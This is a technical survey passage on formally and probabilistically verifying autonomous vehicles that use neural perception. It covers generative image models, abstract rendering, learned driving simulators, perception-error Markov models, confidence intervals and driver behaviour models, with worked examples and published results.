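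| A small network that generates images | Lighting that changes completely between two images | Any image the network cannot generate |
| Bounds on every pixel of a rendered scene | Pixels that vary independently of one another | Errors in the reconstructed scene |

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies the exact approach to an aircraft nearing a runway. The scene consists of two lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. The camera is a perfect pinhole that produces images of 16 by 16 pixels, with each pixel either black or white.

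Tools that verify neural networks work best with piecewise linear functions, and division by Z is not piecewise linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore replaced the aircraft's position and pitch with the image coordinates of the ends of each line, which already include the division. A neural network with hand-set weights can then find the pixels that each line passes through by testing exactly whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four edges. The test takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the whole image.

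They joined this network to the aircraft's control network and checked the pair with an existing tool, one small region of states at a time. The tool found the controller safe, taking 76 seconds per region on average. At that rate, all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. The requirement was modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe combination of position and pitch for 20 steps, or 2 seconds.

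The images are exact for this scene, so the over-approximation comes from the aircraft's motion, where the method allows for the largest difference that could develop between two aircraft starting in the same region. But the scene leaves out shadows, tyre marks and clouds, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that they cannot include noise in the image. On a road, the same method might work for lane markings, but it would not work for a pedestrian, whose outline changes with every step.

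*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also relies on a target of known shape, but allows for uncertainty about the camera and the target. It computes an enclosure of all the images a camera could take from a range of positions, then discards every position that could not have produced the real image. This gives a guaranteed range for the camera's position, whereas a neural network would give a single estimate with no guarantee.

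### A generator in place of the camera

When nobody can write down the geometry of a scene, a neural network can learn to generate images of it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that the braking benchmark relies on. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. One generates images, and the other learns to distinguish them from examples in the training data.

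In the study, a neural network steers an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The researchers took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all on the same 200-metre stretch of runway, and trained a generator to produce such images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables. The latent variables represent whatever else can vary, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

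The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two networks together form a single network that turns a position and a heading into a steering command. The verifier divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it calculates the smallest and largest steering commands that the latent variables could produce. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, is close to the centre line after 16 seconds. They could not rule out that an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards would leave the runway.

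The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure how close these come to the training images, the team used a verification tool to find the nearest image the generator could produce to each one. This showed that one version of the generator never drew the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have ignored half of what the camera records on an ordinary runway. The version used for the proof did much better, but because the comparison used the training images themselves, it doesn't show how well the generator represents other runways or rain.

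Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the idea to the braking car. Much of their difficulty came from the grid rather than the images. In one cell, for example, the car is 59.4 to 60 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 m/s, so it travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds. But a car at the near edge of the cell can cross into the next one, and the verifier then has to allow for it being anywhere in that cell. The calculation therefore lets the car advance 60 centimetres at every step and reach the obstacle in about 5 seconds, although a real car would stop within 2 centimetres.

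Because of this error, the verifier could not prove a single cell safe when it analysed one step at a time. Cai, Fan and Bak then joined copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into a larger network that covers several steps, so that the verifier rounds to whole cells less often. With two steps at a time, the verifier proved 384 cells safe, and with three it proved the 2,669 reported earlier. Slowing the controller from 20 decisions per second to 10 also reduced the undecided cells to 7.4 percent, and slowing it to 5 reduced them to 3.5 percent. The slower controller drove slightly worse, and simulations found crashes in 1.7 percent more cells at 10 decisions per second and 4.4 percent more at 5.

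Akinwande and colleagues settled the original version mainly by calculating forwards from the start to an intermediate moment, and backwards from the crash to the states that could lead to it. If the two sets of states do not overlap, the car is safe. This method decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. Analysing the whole grid took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, including about 1,030 hours on cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

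The images in this benchmark measure 32 by 32 pixels. If an image covers 90 degrees, its focal length is 16 pixels, and a pedestrian at 50 metres is about half a pixel tall. With a 30-degree view, the pedestrian would be only 2 pixels tall. The benchmark can test a verification method, but not whether a car could detect a pedestrian at that distance.

More accurate perception networks are harder to verify. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a simpler convolutional one. In about 10 hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates were off by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 for the convolutional network.

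### What the latent variables should contain

A latent variable in a GAN has no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather or time of day a proof over a given range covers. Katz and colleagues let their latent variables vary between −0.8 and 0.8, after finding that more extreme values often produced flawed images. The braking benchmark has four latent variables, each within 0.01 of zero.

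Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model, a small network whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so the verifier can work with a stated range of conditions. On images outside its training set, the network scored 0.71 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.45 for the GAN. It has 30,000 parameters, compared with the GAN's 430,000.

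This model still allows too much, because the verifier lets the latent variables take new values at every step. The light could jump from noon to dusk and back twenty times a second. Akinwande and colleagues held the conditions fixed during each training drive, and conditions on a real road would be nearly as steady, but the proof does not use this fact. A cell proved safe under these impossible changes is also safe under steady light, but the verifier may fail to prove other cells safe only because it allows the changes.

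Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables, so their network produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that because latent variables have no physical meaning, designers have to choose wide ranges for them, and the verifier ends up considering far more images than the camera would produce. Across a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, the verifier's range for how well the system meets its requirement was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

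Part of this gain comes from leaving out variation in the images. A car 40 metres from a van would always receive the same image, whether it is noon or dusk and whether the van is white or black. This is reasonable for checking a controller in one fixed scene. For a claim about a street, it has the same defect as the two-run model of the parked van, because it omits the dusk images that make the detector fail. Geng and colleagues also train their network so that the controller's commands match on average, while safety depends on the worst case. Physical latent variables are the better choice where conditions vary, provided the verifier can handle the larger set of images.

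### Bounds on every rendered image

Modern rendering methods reconstruct a scene from photographs and produce much more realistic pictures than the crude ones from small generators. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of soft blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, colours and opacities until pictures rendered from the cloud match the photographs. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, instead represents the scene with a neural network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space.

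Both methods mix the colour C of a pixel from everything along the line of sight:

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob or sample, counting from the camera, αᵢ is its opacity, and Tᵢ is the fraction of light that passes through everything in front of it. A half-transparent red blob in front of a white wall therefore appears as an equal mix of red and white.

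*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) carries out this calculation for a whole range of camera positions at once. It computes the darkest and brightest possible values for each pixel, and every image from that range lies within these limits. It then passes the limits to a tool that verifies the neural network that processes the camera's images.

The limits easily become too wide. If a white blob with an opacity between 0.4 and 0.6 is in front of a white wall, and white counts as 1, the blob and the wall each contribute between 0.4 and 0.6 to the pixel. Adding these limits separately gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the pixel must be exactly 1, because when the blob contributes more, the wall contributes less by the same amount. Ji and colleagues rearrange the calculation to preserve this connection. In one example with five samples along a ray, their method gives limits of 0.826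 and 0.926, while the simple method gives 0.780 and 1.029. In 10,000 random trials, the values ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

A moving camera can also change the order in which blobs are mixed, because one blob may pass in front of another. If the program treats each place in the order separately, it may count several blobs as the nearest at once and make the pixel far too bright. Ji and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs, which gives the same image for a fixed camera and much tighter limits for a moving one.

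For scenes rendered at 50 by 50 to 160 by 160 pixels, the calculation took between 4 and 43 minutes per range of camera positions. In an earlier paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that greater accuracy took more computing time. They moved a camera across a street of trees and measured the average gap between the darkest and brightest possible colour of a pixel, on a scale where 1.73 separates black from white. With the movement divided into 100 parts, the gap was 0.47 after 48 minutes of computing, and with 200 parts it was 0.41 after 82 minutes. Random sampling found a gap of 0.18, which is a lower limit on the true gap because samples can miss the extremes.

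Ji and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier. They moved a camera in a full circle around a car, 8 metres away, and divided the circle into 62,832 parts, each covering less than a millimetre of camera movement. The classifier recognised the car in sample images in 96.3 percent of the parts, and they could prove it correct for every image in 76.7 percent. The calculation took almost 15 hours. For a truck, the percentages were 71.8 and 31.9. When they tested an object detector over one metre of camera movement, 47.2 percent of the parts passed the sampling test and 42.4 percent could be proved correct, a smaller gap than for the classifier.

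These proofs cover only single images. Ji and colleagues leave verifying controllers to future work, so nobody has yet used the method to show that a car brakes in time. The limits also treat each pixel independently, so the verifier has to include impossible images, such as one where a pedestrian's left half takes its colours from one camera position and the right half from another. Every result assumes that the reconstructed scene matches the real one.

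### Simulators learned from driving logs

Engineers can use the same rendering methods to turn a recorded drive into a simulator. They reconstruct the road and buildings as one scene and each vehicle as a separate object, using the drive's camera images and lidar data. They can then move or remove a vehicle, or render the scene from a position the recording car never occupied. This makes closed-loop tests possible, because the simulator can produce new images after the ego vehicle brakes or swerves.

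*SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator from Waabi and the University of Toronto. It divides space into cubes, small ones for fine detail and large ones in the distance, and stores simple formulas for colour and surface position in each. The program can project the cubes onto the image, which is fast, or trace rays through them, which also works for lidar, wide-angle lenses and rolling shutter. The simulated camera and lidar use the same scene, so object positions should match between them.

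Rendering speed matters because an automated car may have more than 20 sensors. SaLF renders about 55 camera images and 640 lidar scans per second on one graphics card, after 19 minutes of training per scene. UniSim, an earlier simulator based on neural radiance fields, renders 1.3 images and 12 scans per second and needs 100 minutes of training. Their camera images are similar in quality. SaLF's lidar distances are less accurate, with a median error of 14 centimetres compared with 10 for UniSim, although a larger, slower version of SaLF reduces the error to 11.

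Chen and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences affect driving by running the same driving system on paired real and simulated versions of 187 highway sequences. The highway lidar study also used paired data.

| Measure | UniSim | SaLF |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agreement (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Difference between planned end points after 5 seconds (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.83 |

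SaLF does better on all three measures. Detection agreement here counts two outlines as a match if they overlap by at least half, while the lidar study required 70 percent, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The prediction error of 0.52 compares the forecasts with the paths the vehicles actually took, and without the corresponding error on real data, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the simulator. The difference between the plans is the most useful measure for verification, and SaLF's is still 84 percent as large as UniSim's.

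Chen and colleagues do not state whether the driving system used the cameras, the lidar or both, so the result cannot be attributed to the camera model in particular. The test also used highways, where pedestrians are rare. SaLF would need changes to represent objects that bend or change over time, as a walking pedestrian does. For the braking system, this limitation matters more than any difference in the table.

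### When the car leaves the recorded path

A reconstruction is most reliable near the positions where the cameras recorded the scene. Chen and colleagues trained SaLF on every second image of a drive and tested it on the ones in between, so each test image was taken close to training images. But a simulated car that swerves around an obstacle may move a whole lane to the side, where its camera faces surfaces that no camera recorded.

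A harder test moved the camera 2 metres from its recorded position, where there were no real images for comparison. The test therefore used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. SaLF did about as well as a simulator based on Gaussian splatting. NeuRAD, another simulator, did better, mainly because a neural network retouches its images at the end. Without this network, NeuRAD was no better than SaLF.

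Images can score well on this measure if they look like photographs of streets, even if they show the wrong street. If a van is half a metre out of place in every image, the overall statistics may hardly change, but that error can determine whether a car passes the van or hits it. The retouching network can also fill a gap with a convincing piece of road where a kerb should be, hiding a fault that an engineer could have noticed if the gap had been left visible.

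*PRIMU* (2025) can produce such a warning for Gaussian splatting. The method records how well the original photographs covered each part of the scene and how large the errors were there. It uses this information to predict the likely error in each pixel of an image from a new position. Engineers could then discard a simulated crash or success that depended on a badly reconstructed area. The predictor must be trained on real images from one or a few new positions, so it becomes less reliable as the camera moves further from all of those positions.

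### Scenes with no recording at all

Video world models go further than reconstruction. They learn from large amounts of video to generate the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. The Waymo World Model can therefore generate the tornado and the elephant without recordings of such scenes, but engineers then have no real data to compare them with.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the perception gap as the average difference, over real situations, between the sensor data that the simulator would deliver and the data that the real sensor would deliver. For an encounter with an elephant, there is no real sensor data to compare, so nobody can calculate the gap. The paper distinguishes this from the performance gap, the difference between how well a robot does in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even if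 the simulated images are imperfect, as long as the robot copes with the differences, but measuring it also requires real trials.

Engineers can detect some errors without a recording, because generated images must obey projection. If the car drives from 50 to 40 metres from a standing pedestrian, the pedestrian's height must grow from 34 to about 42 pixels. If the generator draws 38, software that judges distance by height will place the pedestrian at about 45 metres instead of 40. Engineers can also check that objects reappear after being briefly hidden, and that the lidar points lie on the objects in the image. A scene can pass these checks and still be wrong, as when a generated flood has correct perspective but reflects headlights in a way that real water does not.

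A stronger test would withhold real events from the generator's training data. Engineers could remove every recording of a flooded road, generate floods, and compare the driving system's reactions to the generated and recorded ones. Good agreement would give some reason to trust the generator with other events absent from its training data. This test is difficult to arrange for a generator built on a general video model, such as Genie 3, because the original training videos may have included many floods.

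Engineers can also try to reproduce a simulated failure. If a car fails to brake for a generated mattress, they can put a real one on a test track. If the car fails again, the failure is real, however crude the generated images were. A success in simulation is harder to confirm, because the track test covers only one mattress in one light. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that failures found in a world model transfer to a real two-armed robot, but that robot works in a far more limited environment than a street.

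## Giving probabilities to perception errors and drivers

Engineers who cannot describe every image that might reach a neural network can instead measure how often the network gets things wrong. A perception-error model, which describes how perceived values differ from true ones, then replaces the sensor and the network in E. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of error: missing an object, reporting one that does not exist, putting an object in the wrong class, and getting a value such as its position wrong. With the frequencies of such errors, engineers can calculate how likely a crash is, whereas the set-based models of traffic show only whether one is possible.

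### From a table of errors to a crash probability

In its simplest form, the model is a table with a row for each true state and a column for each value the software might report. To fill it in, engineers collect sensor data for which they know the true state, run the network on them and count the answers. For the toy system with the parked van, the result might be:

| True gap | Chance of "obstacle" | Chance of "clear" |
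|---|---|---|
| 3 lengths | 70% | 30% |
| 2 lengths | 90% | 10% |
| 1 length | 98% | 2% |

The table and the toy car's rule of stopping on "obstacle" and rolling on at "clear" together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. From a gap of 3, for example, the car stops with probability 0.7 and rolls on to a gap of 2 with probability 0.3.

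The crash probability is easiest to calculate backwards, starting from a gap of 1, where it is 2 percent. At a gap of 2, a crash requires the detector to miss the van there and again at 1, so the probability is 10 percent of 2 percent, or 0.2 percent. At a gap of 3, it is 30 percent of that, or 0.06 percent, which is 6 crashes in 10,000 approaches.

The same calculation works for any system with a finite number of states. Let α(s, y) be the table's probability that the software reports y when the true state is s. Let g be the controller, which turns y into a command, and f the dynamics, which turn the state and the command into the next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

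P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over every y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, build the chain and compute the probability of reaching a crash. The network can be any size, because the calculation uses only its table. But the only thing the table records about an image is the true state. In the example, a miss at 3 doesn't change the probability of a miss at 2, even if the same low sun would cause both.

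### Ten missed frames

Suppose the braking car fails to stop in time if its detector misses a pedestrian in ten camera frames running, and the detector misses 10 percent of all frames. The crash probability depends on how the misses relate to each other:

| Model of the misses | Result for ten given frames |
|---|---|
| Non-deterministic: any frame may be a miss | A crash is possible |
| Independent: each frame is a miss with probability 0.1 | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
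| Persistent: after one miss, the next frame is a miss with probability 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9% |
| Persistent, with that probability anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95 | 1.3% to 6.3% |

If the misses are independent, the crash that the non-deterministic model reports would happen once in ten billion approaches. For practical purposes this is a false alarm, too rare to justify redesigning a car. The model also reports a possible crash for a detector that fails in 4 percent of approaches, so a developer can't use it to choose between the two detectors.

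The independent model underestimates the risk of a crash. Both detectors miss 10 percent of frames. The persistent one averages only 10 percent because it misses just about 1.1 percent of the frames that follow a detection. Both would score the same in a test on separate, shuffled images, although the persistent detector causes almost 400 million times as many crashes.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that a real detector's results at nearby moments are highly correlated, because the object and its surroundings hardly change. In one of their examples, a lidar detector misses a car for three time steps in a row, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. Before the misses, the tracker (the software that keeps a record of objects between frames) gave the car a 99.9 percent probability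 of existing. If misses are modelled as independent, at a rate of 5 percent, that probability drops to 11 percent after the three misses. Motro and Ghosh instead gave every object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", which changes according to a Markov chain. With the same average miss rate, but a slightly better than even chance that one miss follows another, the probability is still 87.5 percent.

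The change made less difference to overall tracking, raising a standard accuracy score from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. But this score averages over thousands of sightings, and a crash may depend on a single long run of misses.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses the safety of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, using a longer run of misses. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the miss rates from the table above, fourteen consecutive misses have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ if the misses are independent and 2.5 percent if they are persistent.

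Whether the errors can reasonably be assumed independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue for the safety of perception software, gives the example of errors in the measured position of an oncoming car. Errors in successive frames can count as independent if rain causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, because that problem continues from frame to frame.

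Engineers can still represent persistence in a Markov chain by including the recent past in the state. For example, the state "pedestrian at 20 metres" becomes "pedestrian at 20 metres, missed in the last four frames". A counter from 0 to 10 multiplies the number of states by 11, which is manageable, whereas recording which of the last ten frames were misses would multiply it by 1,024.

### Choice and chance in one model

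A Markov chain requires a probability for every transition, but engineers often have none for what another road user will do. A Markov decision process allows for this by giving each state one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. In an environment model, the choice of action represents whatever the engineers cannot or do not want to give probabilities. The verifier computes the highest crash probability over every way of choosing the actions.

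In the toy system, a cyclist might pass in front of the van while the car is 2 lengths away, raising the chance of a missed detection there from 10 to 50 percent. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the model represents it as a nondeterministic choice, with no probability assigned. The crash probability is 0.06 percent without the cyclist and 0.3 percent with the cyclist, and the verifier reports the higher figure.

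The actions in the model can also be the car's. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception software outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and a safety filter uses that set to restrict the car's actions. Each state of the model combines the true situation with the set the software currently outputs.

Learned probabilities are themselves uncertain. An interval Markov decision process therefore gives each transition a range instead of a single number. A distribution p over the next states is allowed if

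l(s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s′) for every next state s′, and Σ p(s′) = 1

The fourth row of the missed-frames table is a small example. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways to read such a range. Either the true probability is fixed but unknown, or an imaginary opponent picks a new value from the range every time the model visits the state. The paper adopts the second reading, which is at least as cautious. Both readings give the same result for the ten frames, because the opponent's best choice is 0.95 every time.

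A convex Markov decision process allows other shapes of uncertainty besides ranges. The only condition is that if two distributions are allowed, every mixture of them is allowed too. One useful shape is the likelihood region, which contains every distribution that explains the recorded data well enough:

Σ h(s′) log p(s′) ≥ β

Here h(s′) is the number of recorded transitions to s′, and a lower β allows more distributions. Suppose that in 100 recorded approaches to a bend, 40 drivers stay in their lane, 40 brake, 10 drift left and 10 drift right. The 95 percent likelihood region allows a probability of up to 20 percent for drifting in either direction, but not for both at once, and limits the total probability of drifting to 33 percent. If engineers replace the region with a separate range for each outcome, the model allows a total of up to 41 percent. The extra 8 points come from combinations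 that are implausible given the data, so the separate ranges over-approximate the probabilities.

Puggelli and colleagues proved that interval and convex models can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the model, although for requirements with a deadline the time also grows in proportion to the deadline. Earlier methods turned an interval model into an ordinary Markov decision process that could be exponentially larger. The polynomial-time proof assumes that the uncertainty in one state is unrelated to the uncertainty in any other, which is often false for a detector. If engineers raise the confidence a detector needs before it reports an obstacle, it misses more pedestrians, but the car brakes less often for shadows. A model that treats these two error rates as unrelated lets both take their worst values at once. The resulting crash probability is a safe upper limit, but it may be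 higher than any real detector would produce.

### Emergency braking with YOLO11

The ranges have to come from data. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 of 200 independent images, the observed miss rate is 10 percent. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for such counts, gives a range of 6.2 to 15 percent. In repeated experiments, at least 95 percent of ranges calculated this way would contain the true miss rate.

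A row of the table also covers more than one true distance. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, showed that both problems matter for an emergency braking system, and proposed a way to build the model in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the network detects the obstacle.
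3. Fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, read off how much the detection probability changes within each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

The third step is necessary because a confidence interval covers only the average detection probability in a bin. In a test with an artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues made the true probability fall with distance, from 62 percent at 30 metres to 50 percent at 35 metres and 38 percent at 40 metres. The average for this bin is 50 percent, so even a million images would give a narrow interval around 50 that excludes the true probability at most distances in the bin. The third step adds 24 points on each side, giving a range of 26 to 74 percent, which contains every true value but is twice as wide as necessary. Smaller bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals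 are wider.

The engineers first choose δ, the risk they accept of an unlucky data set. With n bins, they calculate each interval at a confidence of 1 − δ/n, so 50 bins require 99.9 percent each for 95 percent overall. The method then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true probability of the car meeting its requirement lies between the lowest and highest values the model checker computes. This holds if the model of the controller and the car's motion contains every real movement, and if the fitted curve does not underestimate how much detection varies within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues write that the second condition largely held in their tests and leave its theory to future work.

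They then used a real detector, a version of the neural network YOLO11, in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle, a red Toyota Prius. To fill the table, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 m/s, starting about 210 metres away, and obtained 181,000 results. For comparison, they did another 500 runs with the braking system in control, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true crash probability between 62 and 70 percent.

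The range from the full method contained the measured result for every bin width tested. Without the widening step, this was true only for small bins. An earlier method, which treats the observed rates in the table as exact, never produced a range that contained the measured result.

This is good evidence that ignoring the uncertainty gives wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about a car good enough to sell, because the crash rate is easy to measure in a system that crashes two times out of three. The model also assumes that a detection depends on the distance and not on earlier events. Its ranges allow the worst miss rate at each distance, but the misses are still independent, as in the second row of the missed-frames table. Confidence intervals calculated as if all the images were independent are also too narrow. Each approach produced about 360 images, only some 60 centimetres apart,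 so neighbouring ones must have looked almost the same. A bin 5 metres wide contained over 4,000 images, but they came from only 500 approaches.

### One table for bright light and one for dark

If darkness causes a long run of errors, engineers can make a separate table for dark conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aeroplane's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The network classified the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. In dark images taken on the centreline with the plane pointing straight ahead, it reported the correct state 499 times, but 621 times it reported the right position and a heading more than about 12 degrees off to one side.

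The researchers built one Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the probability that, within 20 time steps, the plane strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees from it. They assumed that the plane starts in the right position with a probability of at least 90 percent, and the results below are the worst case under that assumption.

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of failure |
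|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for bright and dark images, as if the lighting were drawn at random again at every step. This repeats the mistake of assuming independence. It understates the danger on a dark taxiway and overstates the danger in good light by a factor of ten.

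To combine periods quickly, the method first summarises each one. A column of numbers, b, gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix, A, gives the probability of ending in each of the other states. For one period followed by another, the summary is

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second equation adds the probability of failure in the first period to that in the second, with the second weighted by how likely the plane is to be in each position when the first period ends. Calculating the summaries for the taxiway took 80 seconds on a laptop, and the researchers could then combine them in any order.

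A further rule covers sequences that nobody knows in advance. Let φ be a condition on the probabilities of the plane's possible states. Suppose that whenever φ holds at the start of a period, the probability of failure in that period is at most ε, and φ holds again at the end if the plane has not failed. Then, over any k periods in any order, the probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright light alone, the researchers proved this with ε = 0.01, which limits the probability of failure to 9.6 percent over 10 periods and 63 percent over 100. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed ε = 0.306, which raises the limit to 52 percent over just two periods.

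The rule can be very pessimistic. In the study's other example, a simulated racing car with a 21-ray lidar, it gives a limit of 43 percent for any four segments that are straight or turn right. The exact calculation gives 6.9 percent for four right turns from a good starting position. Part of the difference is that the rule also covers worse starting positions. The exact calculation gives 34 percent for four left turns, so a developer would know to work on left turns.

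Unlike Cleaveland and colleagues, the researchers treat the measured frequencies as exact, so the guarantee holds for the tables and does not allow for small samples. It also assumes that the light stays the same throughout a period and that, for a given light, the errors depend only on the current state. The researchers advise readers to take the calculated probabilities "with a grain of salt". The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable than any single percentage because the difference is so large.

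### Drivers as Markov chains

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) uses the same mathematics to model the driver, who is part of E if the car is only partly automated. Several people drove four courses in a simulator while a Kinect, a camera that tracks body movements, recorded their arm positions. To distract them, a phone app prompted them to answer calls or text messages.

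Sadigh and colleagues sorted the recordings into 150 groups according to the road ahead and the driver's posture. For each group, they collected the driver's steering over the next 1.2 seconds and calculated where the car would go at about 60 mph. They used the shares of paths that stayed in the right lane, moved to the left lane or left the road as transition probabilities. They then linked groups together to model a longer drive through a right turn and a left turn, with or without an obstacle before the first turn.

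They then calculated the probability of leaving the road for three drivers. It was higher when a driver was distracted, and for all three it was higher with the obstacle. One driver often ended up in the left lane, and another hardly ever braked. Treating the measured shares as exact gave noticeably lower probabilities of leaving the road than allowing for uncertainty. Separate ranges gave the highest probabilities, and the researchers preferred the likelihood region because its results were in between.

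The study's "confidence level" measures trust in the data, so a higher level gives a smaller region, the opposite of the usual convention. At 100 percent, the region contains only the measured shares. For a measured share p, the range at level C runs from C·p to (2 − C)·p. If 20 of 100 paths leave the road, the range at 95 percent is 19 to 21 percent, and it would be the same for 2,000 of 10,000 paths. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 20 out of 100 is about 13 to 29 percent. The likelihood region does depend on the number of paths, but at the study's 95 percent level it would contain the true probabilities in well under half of repeated experiments. The study shows how to verify an uncertain model of a driver, but the uncertainty it includes is much too small to support a safety claim.

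Later models differ mainly in where the probabilities come from. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) starts from a psychological model of how drivers perceive the road and decide to change lanes, and turns it into a Markov chain for PRISM. The full model has seven continuous variables, and dividing each finely would create too many states for the calculation to be possible. The paper therefore keeps five, one of which records only whether the car is in the left or the right lane. As a result, the model cannot represent a car drifting within its lane.

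Bai, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based probabilistic modeling and verifying driver behavior using MDP*, learn a Markov decision process from data to monitor drivers and predict their state. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models how much of the driving people want to leave to the car as a journey goes on. It uses simple Markov chains based on a user study and leaves open the use of richer models with hidden states.

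A driver's next action often depends on the past as well as the present. A driver who has waited two minutes at a junction may accept a smaller gap than one who has just arrived, although both cars are in the same position. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues argued in 2017 that real drivers often violate the distributions that probabilistic driver models assume, and that Markov models also assume the next action depends only on the current state. They proposed the sets of observed trajectories described earlier, which need neither assumption but give no probabilities. Engineers could also add the waiting time to the state, if they have enough recordings of drivers who waited that long.

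### Rare errors

Estimating a small probability takes a lot of data. If a detector makes no mistake in 1,000 independent images, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that its miss rate is below 0.3 percent. The probability that a miss continues into the next frame is harder to measure, because only the frames after a miss provide information about it. If a recording contains 100 misses and another miss follows 90 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for this probability is 82 to 95 percent, close to the range in the missed-frames example. Recording 100 misses takes about 1,000 frames if the detector misses 10 percent of them, but about a million if it misses one in 10,000.

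Probabilistic models seem to avoid this difficulty by multiplying probabilities. The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ for ten independent misses comes from a single miss rate that engineers can measure in an afternoon. To confirm the figure directly, they would have to record about 30 billion approaches without a failure. This is infeasible, so the figure depends entirely on the assumption of independence. Engineers can, however, measure how often two, three and four misses occur in a row, which would quickly reveal the persistent detector.

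### Changed conditions

A table describes the conditions in which engineers collected the data. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) represents the persistence of errors well by modelling a detector that switches between working and failing at fixed average rates, and uses the model to design an adaptive cruise control. But the method needs these rates in advance, and the paper acknowledges that they may change with weather, traffic and light.

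In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check whether the ranges of error rates estimated in one environment still hold in another. They first build an interval model from data collected in one environment and use it to calculate the lowest probability that the system is safe. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

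Suppose the 20 misses in 200 images above gave a range of 6.2 to 15 percent for the miss rate, and a new test at dusk finds 12 misses in 100 images. If all miss rates were considered equally likely before the new test, the probability that the miss rate at dusk lies in the old range is about 76 percent. If the new test instead finds 30 misses in 100 images, that probability is below 0.1 percent, and the old safety calculation no longer applies.

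The result is a guarantee with two levels, for example "with 76 percent confidence, the car is safe in at least 99 percent of drives". Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route-following task and on a benchmark in which a car that estimates its position from camera images must climb a hill. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

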